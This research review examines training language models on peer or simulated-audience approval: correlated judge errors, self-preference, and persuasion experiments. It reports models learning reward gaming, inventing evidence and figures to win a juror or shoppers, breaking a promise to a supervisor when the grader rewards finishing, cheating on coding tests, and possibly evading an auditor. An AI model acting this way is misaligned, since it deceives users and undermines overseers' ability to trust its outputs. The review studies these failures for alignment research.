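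Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how well voting corrected individual errors in a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, their vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The panel's vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

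Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as mistakes are defensible readings. But even on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4 to 6 independent judges on the same tasks. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which weakens the case that peers who explain their judgments will correct one another.

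*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three commercial models and found that their errors were several times more correlated than human forecasters' errors typically are. Peers in a simulated society often run on a single model, so their errors are probably even more correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made up of copies of one model. For each correlation, the table adds the largest number of independent judges a panel could be equivalent to, however many similar members developers added.

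| Judges | Error correlation | Ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* |
| Copies of a MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.4–1.5 | *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, safety preferences | 0.60 | 1.7 | Hossain and colleagues |
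| The same three, general preferences | 0.56 | 1.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.6 | Kohli |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 4.9 | Hossain and colleagues |

If the hundred agents in Sandbox were as similar to one another as copies of Qwen3, together they would provide barely more information than one judge. Their different memories probably make them somewhat less alike, but nobody has measured by how much.

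The table also shows a trade-off between accuracy and independence. The small open models are the most independent, but they were right only 63 percent of the time on RewardBench. The three frontier models made far fewer mistakes, but they had a larger proportion of them in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure of similarity. Developers may therefore find it harder to assemble a varied panel as models improve.

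Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench. Yet the vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety preferences, the mixed panel had the most accurate vote, at 71.3 percent, but one of those three models does about as well by itself.

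A low correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that a panel is reliable either. When Hossain and colleagues simulated mistakes concentrated in one group of judges, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel then seemed equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, but its majority decisions became less reliable. They also trained small models with DPO on examples that a consensus of judges had approved. When at least a fifth of the source data was contaminated, the trained models favoured better answers by a smaller margin, though their accuracy in choosing between answers didn't clearly change.

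Kohli's results also suggest a limit to what ESA could achieve with language models. Giving more weight to judges that had done well on questions with known answers raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent and made no difference on three other tests. ESA would go further by eventually concentrating its weights on the most accurate judge. But ESA relies on finding a truthful minority, which this panel lacked, since even its most accurate judge got 28 percent of the items wrong.

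### Peers that prefer their own kind

Shared knowledge can also bias a judge towards particular models. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if the judge makes the same mistake. In their data, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across the whole set, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

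Some apparent self-preference is good judgment, because a strong model's own answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues for another control. On hard questions, a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right, so researchers should first measure how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from a comparable model.

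Some studies that take such precautions still find that models prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8 percent, so anonymity would not have prevented the bias. One suspected cause is that models favor text that is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all highly predictable to the judge. The judge still clearly preferred its own answers on a coding test, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 would mean no preference, but showed almost no preference on a health test, with a ratio of 1.03.

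The effect also varies between models. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38 to +90 percent on one test, so some judges underrate their own work. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the preferences were small, and a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on Qwen models than the other judges were.

Self-preference may do little harm in a society that runs on one model, because every peer rates text written by its own model and a uniform bonus doesn't change the order of the ratings. In a mixed society, the bonus depends on which model wrote the answer. A Llama agent could then earn better ratings from Qwen peers by writing more like Qwen, whether or not its answers improved. Adding a different model to make errors more independent may therefore also give agents a new way to win approval.

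### What a different base model adds

CoMAS directly tests variety in peer training. Besides training two copies of Qwen2.5-3B together, Xue and colleagues paired one with Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size from Meta. They report that the mixed pair gained 2.21 points over the untrained model with single answers, 2.78 with Consistency and 2.13 in Debate, where several agents discuss a problem before answering. The benefit of mixing is the difference between the two trained pairs, which one can calculate by averaging the paper's detailed results over the seven tests.

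| Way of answering | Untrained | Two Qwen agents | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.2 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Consistency | 56.9 | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Debate | 56.5 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| AutoGen | 33.5 | 43.2 | 40.1 |

Mixing raised scores by about 1.9 points with both single answers and Consistency, and by 1.0 in Debate, but lowered them by 3.1 in AutoGen. Nearly half the gain with single answers came from the coding test HumanEval, where the score rose from 67.7 to 73.8. Part of that rise could be luck, because HumanEval scores varied more than those on any other test when Xue and colleagues repeated their main evaluation with different random seeds.

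Variety among the agents still seems to have helped more than having more of them. Outside AutoGen, four copies of Qwen scored slightly below the mixed pair, although their run produced four times as many training samples as a two-agent run. More data could also explain much of the improvement from one agent to four, since the four agents had sixteen times as many samples as a single agent. Xue and colleagues present that improvement as evidence that the method scales with the number of agents.

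It is less clear that the mixed pair did better because its members corrected each other's scoring errors. Xue and colleagues didn't measure how closely the two models' errors matched, or whether approval became a better sign of correctness. Llama may instead have contributed solutions that Qwen wouldn't have found. Goel and colleagues similarly found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the two had different strengths. Combining different strengths is a good reason to mix models, but it would apply even if their ratings were easy to game.

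The first few different models probably provide most of the benefit to the ratings themselves. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had about 35 percent less bias than a single judge when rating sentiment and toxicity, and that further judges added little. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation in the nine-judge panel would make it equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, up from 2.2. Restricting the panel to one model per developer didn't make it more independent, so halving the correlation would require peers that differ in more than who developed them.

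These figures probably overstate the protection against gaming, because they describe errors on answers that nobody had optimised to fool the panel. A phrasing that fools every peer hardly affects the measured correlation if only one in a thousand phrasings does so, but live training could still find and reinforce it. A panel of four different evaluators did not prevent the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw.

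## What models learn when they are trained to win over a simulated audience

An ordinary-looking text can fool a whole panel of judges if it contains a made-up detail that none of them is able to notice. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social-media users, and checked how often the models' texts contained false or harmful material before and after training.

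These judges are an audience rather than peers, because they choose between texts but never write any for others to judge. They can't exchange high marks, and their standards don't change as the models learn, so the experiment can't show anything about mutual approval or reputation. Only the basic mechanism carries over to a simulated society. Language models choose between texts, and training makes texts like the chosen ones more likely. The observers in Stable Alignment are an audience in the same sense.

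### Pitches, speeches and posts

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, each with a short biography. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each person read two texts, wrote down some thoughts about them and picked one. During training, the same model wrote both texts from the same source, and it learned to imitate the one that the majority chose.

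After training, El and Zou had the audience choose between texts from the trained and untrained versions of each model. The trained versions won between 50.1 and 57.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked every text for problems, and the table gives the percentage it flagged. "Choices" refers to models trained only on the winning texts, and "choices and reasons" refers to models also trained on the audience's written thoughts.

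| Model and problem | Untrained | Choices | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen, populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Qwen, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
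| Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Llama, populism in campaign statements | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Llama, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Llama, unsafe encouragement in posts | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten problems became more common with both kinds of training. Disinformation in Qwen's posts changed the most, rising 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by up to 57.1 percent, but only from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of pitches. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent even though the audience liked the trained model's posts slightly better.

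"Disinformation" here means numbers that GPT-4o found in a post but not in its source. This includes harmless invented numbers but excludes invented quotations. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. The check for misrepresentation more broadly covers anything that might break American rules on deceptive selling. For a watch case, the untrained model wrote nothing about the material. The version trained on choices praised its "high-quality materials", and the version trained on both choices and reasons described "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description.

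Some of the headline figures combine different runs. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. The gain came from Llama trained on choices and reasons, while the rise in disinformation came from Qwen trained on choices alone, whose vote share rose only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run.

### People liked the pitches too

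A model could win over GPT-4o-mini by exploiting a quirk in its preferences that people don't share. El and Zou tested this by showing people pairs of descriptions of 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained on choices and reasons. People said they would be more likely to buy from the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. The simulated audience had preferred that model's pitches 55.9 percent of the time.

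El and Zou calculate that such a result would be very unlikely by chance, but they treat the 925 answers as independent. The answers came from 38 people, and about 19 people judged each pair, so one unusually good pitch could account for many of the votes. The result is still reasonable evidence that the audience's approval had some value to a seller. People reported only what they would buy, so the survey doesn't show whether the pitches were accurate.

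The close match is a little surprising, because simulated people don't always behave like real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared the two in conversation, found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. In conversations with human users, sycophancy on one side encouraged it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next turn. A simulated audience may therefore predict which of two product descriptions people will prefer but still poorly predict how they would respond over a long exchange.

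### Do written reasons help?

Stable Alignment trains partly on peers' written comments, and its defenders expect words to be harder to game than a score. El and Zou's two training methods provide a partial test of this. When the model trains on choices alone, the loss for each source text s is

L_choices = −log π(w | s)

where w is the winning text, together with the notes the model wrote to itself beforehand, and π(w | s) is the probability that the model gives to writing it. The other method adds a term for the audience's thoughts:

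L_reasons = L_choices − λ · Σ log π(tᵢ | s, m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two competing texts, and tᵢ is what person i wrote about them. The sum runs over all twenty people, and λ is 1. The model therefore has to imitate the winning text and predict what each person thought of both texts. Most of what it learns to predict is comments. If the winning text and its notes come to 300 words and each comment to 50, comments make up 1,000 of the 1,300 words.

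Training on reasons won slightly more approval on average in all three tasks, but it didn't make the texts more honest. El and Zou ran the whole experiment with two simulated audiences, which gives 20 comparisons between the methods. Training on reasons produced more flagged texts in 13 of them, fewer in 5 and the same number in 2. Most of these differences are small, so it is safer to conclude that training on reasons had no clear effect on the number of flagged texts than that it increased the number.

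This makes sense because written reasons, though they can be more informative than a vote, contain only what the audience knows and cares about. A shopper who likes the sound of soft silicone will write that down, and the model learns that shoppers like to hear about soft silicone. The shopper can't object that the case may not be made of silicone, because they haven't seen the product description.

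The comments may also have taught the models GPT-4o-mini's taste. El and Zou mention that a simulated audience might prefer text in its own style. When they trained GPT-4o-mini itself, the comments no longer had a consistent advantage over choices alone. One explanation is that the comments had little to teach a model that already shared the audience's preferences. (They could run this only for sales and posts, because OpenAI's training service rejected the election task.)

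The test is partial because these models learn only to predict what the audience will write, whereas agents in Stable Alignment also revise their answers. The use of comments in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Stable Alignment. The model writes a draft, a judge gives it a score and a written critique, and the model uses the critique to write a second version. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on both versions, so it learns to write the better one without a critique.

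Sun and colleagues compared this with training on scores alone, across a range of tasks that involve simulating people. The model averaged 0.533 without either kind of training, 0.678 when trained on scores alone, and 0.726 when trained with critiques. The most relevant task is a social game in which two agents pursue private goals, such as selling an item for at least a certain price. The judge checks, among other things, whether an agent gives away a secret. The model trained on scores alone became worse at keeping secrets as training went on, while the one trained with critiques largely kept its ability.

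The judge in this experiment was a language model that commented separately on each item in a checklist, so a good sale couldn't hide a leaked secret. The twenty shoppers had no checklist and nothing to check the pitches against. Language-model judges also measured the improvement in the social game, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may share biases. But critiques also raised accuracy from 82 to 93 percent on ToMi, a test with known answers that involves tracking what characters in a story believe, so they did more than help the model please the judge.

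### Small numbers

*Moloch's Bargain* reports relative increases that sound more dramatic than the underlying counts. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of 1,024 pitches, or from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. Disinformation in its posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is hard to attribute to chance. That is the only increase in the table that clearly stands out from chance if we treat the texts from before and after training as independent samples. The next most striking change is the fall in Llama's posts.

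El and Zou report standard deviations from running GPT-4o's check three times. These measure how consistent the check is, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

The experiment with the second audience gives some idea of the natural variation. Its members had an age, sex, level of education, income and place of residence, but no biography. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so their results should have been about the same in both experiments. Yet GPT-4o found invented numbers in 1.66 percent of the untrained Qwen's posts in the first experiment and 2.70 percent in the second. For Llama, the figures were 7.78 and 5.86 percent, a difference of almost two points without any training. Llama's fall of 2.25 points after training, the one exception in the table, may therefore be natural variation.

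Harm also rose less consistently with the second audience. Populism and misrepresentation increased in every run, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Overall, 13 of 20 harm rates rose, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Yet the models' average gains in approval were larger with the second audience in five of six comparisons, which suggests that winning approval doesn't always require dishonesty. El and Zou suggest that false numbers and unsafe encouragement may appeal to particular worldviews and experiences, which only the biographies include.

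The largest increase is also puzzling. A winning post can contain an invented number only if at least one of the two competing posts does, so choosing a winner from each pair can at most double the share of such posts. Since 1.66 percent of the untrained Qwen's posts contain an invented number, at most about 3.3 percent of the winners can, even if the audience chose such a post whenever it saw one. Imitating the winners perfectly would not raise the share above that limit, but Qwen reached 3.97 percent with choices alone and 4.79 percent with reasons.

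Perhaps the untrained model's true rate was higher than 1.66 percent. At 2.70 percent, the ceiling would be about 5.4 percent. Otherwise, the training must have made Qwen less careful in a way that had little to do with which posts won. The sales task suggests the same thing, since Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its pitches won only 50.1 percent of the time. El and Zou could have tested this by training a third version of each model on texts picked at random, but they did not. If invented numbers became just as common in that version, the audience would not be the cause.

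### A model as detector

GPT-4o's flags could be wrong too. El and Zou compared them with human labels on 100 examples, 20 for each problem. People and GPT-4o agreed on 18 of the 20 examples for every problem except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

That is good agreement, but the sample contained equal numbers of good and bad texts, whereas problems are rare in practice. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest pitches, it would produce about ten false alarms per test, more than the total it flagged for the untrained Qwen. Ten honest examples per problem are too few to rule out that error rate. False alarms would cancel out if they were equally common before and after training. But trained models probably write in a pushier style, and if GPT-4o reacts to the style, the count could rise even if false statements did not. A simple program that compared each text with its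 source would avoid most of this uncertainty for invented numbers.

### A prosecutor with no opponent

The harm that *Moloch's Bargain* reports may come from seeking approval rather than from having a rival. The paper is about competition, but its training involves little of it. Both texts come from the same model, and the instructions never mention a rival. The audience compares the two texts, as people do when developers collect data for an ordinary reward model.

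Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed the second text. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model plays the prosecutor and has a list of the evidence. Another plays a juror, who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states how likely a conviction is. There is no defence lawyer. The reward is the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

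The prosecutors were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10 percent chance of conviction, the untrained models raised that chance by 49 and 37 percentage points, respectively. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. They also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six, although they were instructed to be honest. With a neutral juror, who started at 50 percent, the smaller model invented evidence in 73 percent of trials, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn juror.

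One of these cases was the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804. Rumours of a ghost had frightened people in the area, and a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothes. A model playing the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. The claim would help convict Smith, but it wasn't in the evidence.

The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues cite 2025 work by Williams and colleagues that had already found more deception in models trained on user feedback.

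This kind of harm therefore doesn't require a rival. However, the juror reports a belief rather than how much it likes the prosecutor, so the experiment doesn't quite test approval. Wei and colleagues also class compliments as an acceptable way to persuade, so a model that had learned to flatter the juror would not have counted as misaligned.

Honest methods could also earn a high reward. In 8,800 simulated trials, logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, but so were invented evidence, distorted evidence and telling the juror what to conclude. The reward doesn't distinguish between these methods, so training can favour whichever is easiest to find.

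### An audience that can't check

In both experiments, the judges couldn't see the facts that the text was supposed to match. El and Zou also told their shoppers that the two pitches were for different products, when both described the same one, so an invented feature would have looked like a real advantage. El and Zou expect that real users might penalise invented facts, because they can draw on other knowledge.

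Peers in a simulated society can often judge an answer better than the juror can, because they see the same question as the agent that answers it and can work through a calculation or a puzzle themselves. But they can't easily check a claim about a recent event or a study's findings, so on such questions they are in much the same position as the juror unless the society gives them access to sources. An opposing critic, like the one in CoMAS, could take the place of the missing defence lawyer, but a critic who hasn't seen the evidence can only say that a claim sounds doubtful.

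The models trained as prosecutors may not always have been able to tell that their claims were false. Wei and colleagues gave the models invented claims from the trials, along with the evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. The models accepted more of the false claims as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. Training rewarded the models for using invented evidence, and it may also have weakened their ability to distinguish it from real evidence.

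### Attempts to prevent the harm

Training with a simulated user can also go wrong when the user's role isn't to give approval. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), the agent carries out tasks for a simulated user who gives instructions and answers questions. When the user's replies varied little, the agent's reward stayed high in training while its real ability to do the tasks declined. It had apparently learned to phrase its questions to get helpful replies from this particular user. Making the user's replies more random reduced the problem, probably because the agent could no longer rely on exact responses. But random variation wouldn't remove a preference for compliments that affects every reply.

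Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models a list of permitted and forbidden strategies. They also trained some of the models on examples of honest prosecutions before reinforcement learning began. Both steps reduced misconduct at first, by up to 45 percent for the smaller model when it was trained on examples from GPT-5.4-mini. But once reinforcement learning on the juror's belief began, the models soon returned to forbidden strategies. In some cases, a model's argument broke the rules even though its written reasoning had acknowledged them.

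Penalties worked better. An auditor, played by the same model as the juror, checked each trial for 11 misaligned strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. If a prosecutor uses two of them, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe, and raises the chance of conviction from 10 to 95 percent, the reward is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, ignoring the bonus for format. An honest prosecutor who raises it only to 60 percent receives 0.5, which is more than 0.25 but less than the 0.85 the dishonest prosecutor would have received without the penalties.

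After 200 steps, penalties had reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by about 57 percent for the smaller model and 55 percent for the larger. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the reductions were 72 and 60 percent. The models still became more persuasive, but much less so than without penalties. Misconduct such as dictating a verdict declined more than the distortion of facts. One reason may be that the penalty counts each strategy only once per trial, so a prosecutor who has already invented one piece of evidence receives no further penalty for inventing five more.

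The same auditor imposed the penalties and later counted the strategies, so some of the improvement could come from models learning to break the rules in ways the auditor doesn't recognise. That would be another case of reward gaming. A different auditor, or people given the evidence, could check this.

Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise invented evidence while training them to persuade. The models learned to recognise it almost perfectly, but they used misaligned strategies about as often as models without the recognition training.

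## Whether the trained model conforms, flatters or seeks approval

Some of Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models could recognise invented evidence almost perfectly, yet they kept using dishonest tactics. We can't tell from their behaviour alone what they had learned. A model may have learned a fixed habit, such as adding an impressive detail to every argument, or it may have learned to work out what its judge will approve of and provide it. Only the approval-seeking model would adapt to a different judge.

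### The same answer for different reasons

As long as the peers approve only of right answers, a model that seeks their approval gives the same answers as one that seeks to be right. Training uses only the peers' ratings, so it can't favour either model, and more test questions won't distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. The paper compares a reward-seeking model to a system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output, so approval-seeking is reward-seeking with peers as the grader. Measuring it requires finding out what the model would have done if it had believed that the grader preferred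 something else.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented documents rather than adding a sentence to its prompt, which a capable model may take for a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one of their examples and ignored the grader's stated preference. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, set in a world where the belief is true. In one such world, OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks to programs that build lists with a comprehension (a compact one-line form) than to programs that use a loop. The documents never show a model acting on the grader's preference, because the trained model could then copy that behavior.

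Changing one belief at a time didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues solved this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

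R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

The result is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. Most comparisons use the difference in log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of the difference in the shares R themselves, because a share close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to change.

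Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users even for the version trained to please users. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

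They then tested four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

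The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with log-odds gaps calculated from the percentages.

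| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. It became honest when documents convinced it that the grader rewards honesty, which would fit a model that had previously assumed its grader wanted the job done.

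Training that rewards cheating can also make a model more responsive to its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. Swapping the beliefs about the grader changed the original model's use of comprehensions on short Python tasks by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned the tricks this version had learned, so its training seems to have made it more willing in general to satisfy the grader. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, another open model, where the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

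None of these graders was a simulated peer, and the o3 result comes from a single training run. But the reason Højmark and colleagues give for the rise doesn't depend on who does the grading. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model score higher under almost any reward, including an accurate one. Better peers or better rules could therefore reduce gaming without removing the incentive to work out what the graders reward.

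This should matter most in live systems like CoMAS. LLaMA had less opportunity to learn the strategy in Stable Alignment, where it trained on a finished record, although the self-critic data did teach it to predict its judges' comments. A varied panel of judges could discourage the strategy, because no single habit would please everyone, or encourage it, because finding out who is judging would become more useful.

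A model may also seek reward in one context and not in another. A peer-trained model might seek approval in discussions but answer an ordinary exam honestly, so good exam results wouldn't rule out approval-seeking.

### Agents that give in to their peers

Far more research covers how models behave when simulated peers disagree with them. Most of these models have not been trained on peers' approval, so the results are a baseline for peer training. The usual design follows a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which participants answered after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer. They went along with the group on about 32 percent of these critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). That paper puts language models in the same position, with seven peers who give no reasons for their answers.

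Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, ran the largest of these experiments. They asked 23 open models questions from MMLU, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (obscure facts), then asked each question again after describing what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the peers' wrong one.

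| What the peers do | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer is wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most are wrong, one is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four are wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four are wrong and sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four are wrong and give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The short reason made little difference, so most of these changes count as conformity. Rates on MMLU with four wrong peers ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 percent across models, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

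Conforming can be reasonable, though. Agreement among four models is some evidence for an answer, and a model that has guessed has little reason to keep its own. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, conformity was higher where the models were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92. But guessing doesn't explain all of the conformity. When Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept after a single peer disagreed, four peers still overturned 14.7 percent of them on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

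A model that ignored its peers completely would score perfectly on this test, so Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model accepted a correction when it was wrong and its peers were right. They tried five prompts intended to make models less conformist, and every prompt that clearly helped models keep their right answers also made them accept fewer corrections. With the strongest prompt, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer of the corrections. Asking models to work through the problem first was the only method that improved both measures, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, models kept 77.9 percent of their right answers, up from 70.7 percent, and accepted 72.5 percent of corrections, up from 62.9 percent.

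A dissenting peer can make a model less likely to conform, especially if the dissenter gives the right answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that conformity rises sharply when the majority grows from five of six peers to all six. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one peer with the right answer made models noticeably more resistant to the majority, but a dissenter who offered a second wrong answer barely helped. Appointing a contrarian to prevent conformity in a simulated society may therefore help little unless the contrarian is sometimes right.

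### When the peers give reasons

Models also change their answers when they see no disagreement. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer the same questions and selected the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three conditions: with no information about its peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. With no information about peers, 37 percent of the answers changed. A study without this control would have attributed many of those changes to peer influence.

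Of the answers that stayed the same when the question was asked again, 29.3 percent changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only the peers' answers. These 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new mistakes and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers changed only when the peers also gave their reasoning. Of these, 146 were corrections, 166 were new mistakes and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. Most should have been corrections if the agents were good at weighing reasons.

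The raw counts make the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because about half of those that were wrong and kept their answer when asked again had no peer with the right answer to follow. After adjusting for what the peers offered, Hao and colleagues found that agents who saw full reasoning adopted an available correction about 40 percent of the time and an available harmful change about 32 percent of the time. This suggests the agents had only a limited ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. The agents' majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time, whether they had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

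Hao and colleagues also deliberately wrote bad arguments. In 500 cases, a model received a correct answer as its own starting point, and one peer offered a wrong alternative. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer offers | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
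| General remarks that don't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary debate. The longer texts may also have been persuasive partly because they were long. Still, a plausible argument for the wrong answer worked best on all three models. If peers respond the same way when they rate answers, a model in training can earn approval with arguments that only sound good.

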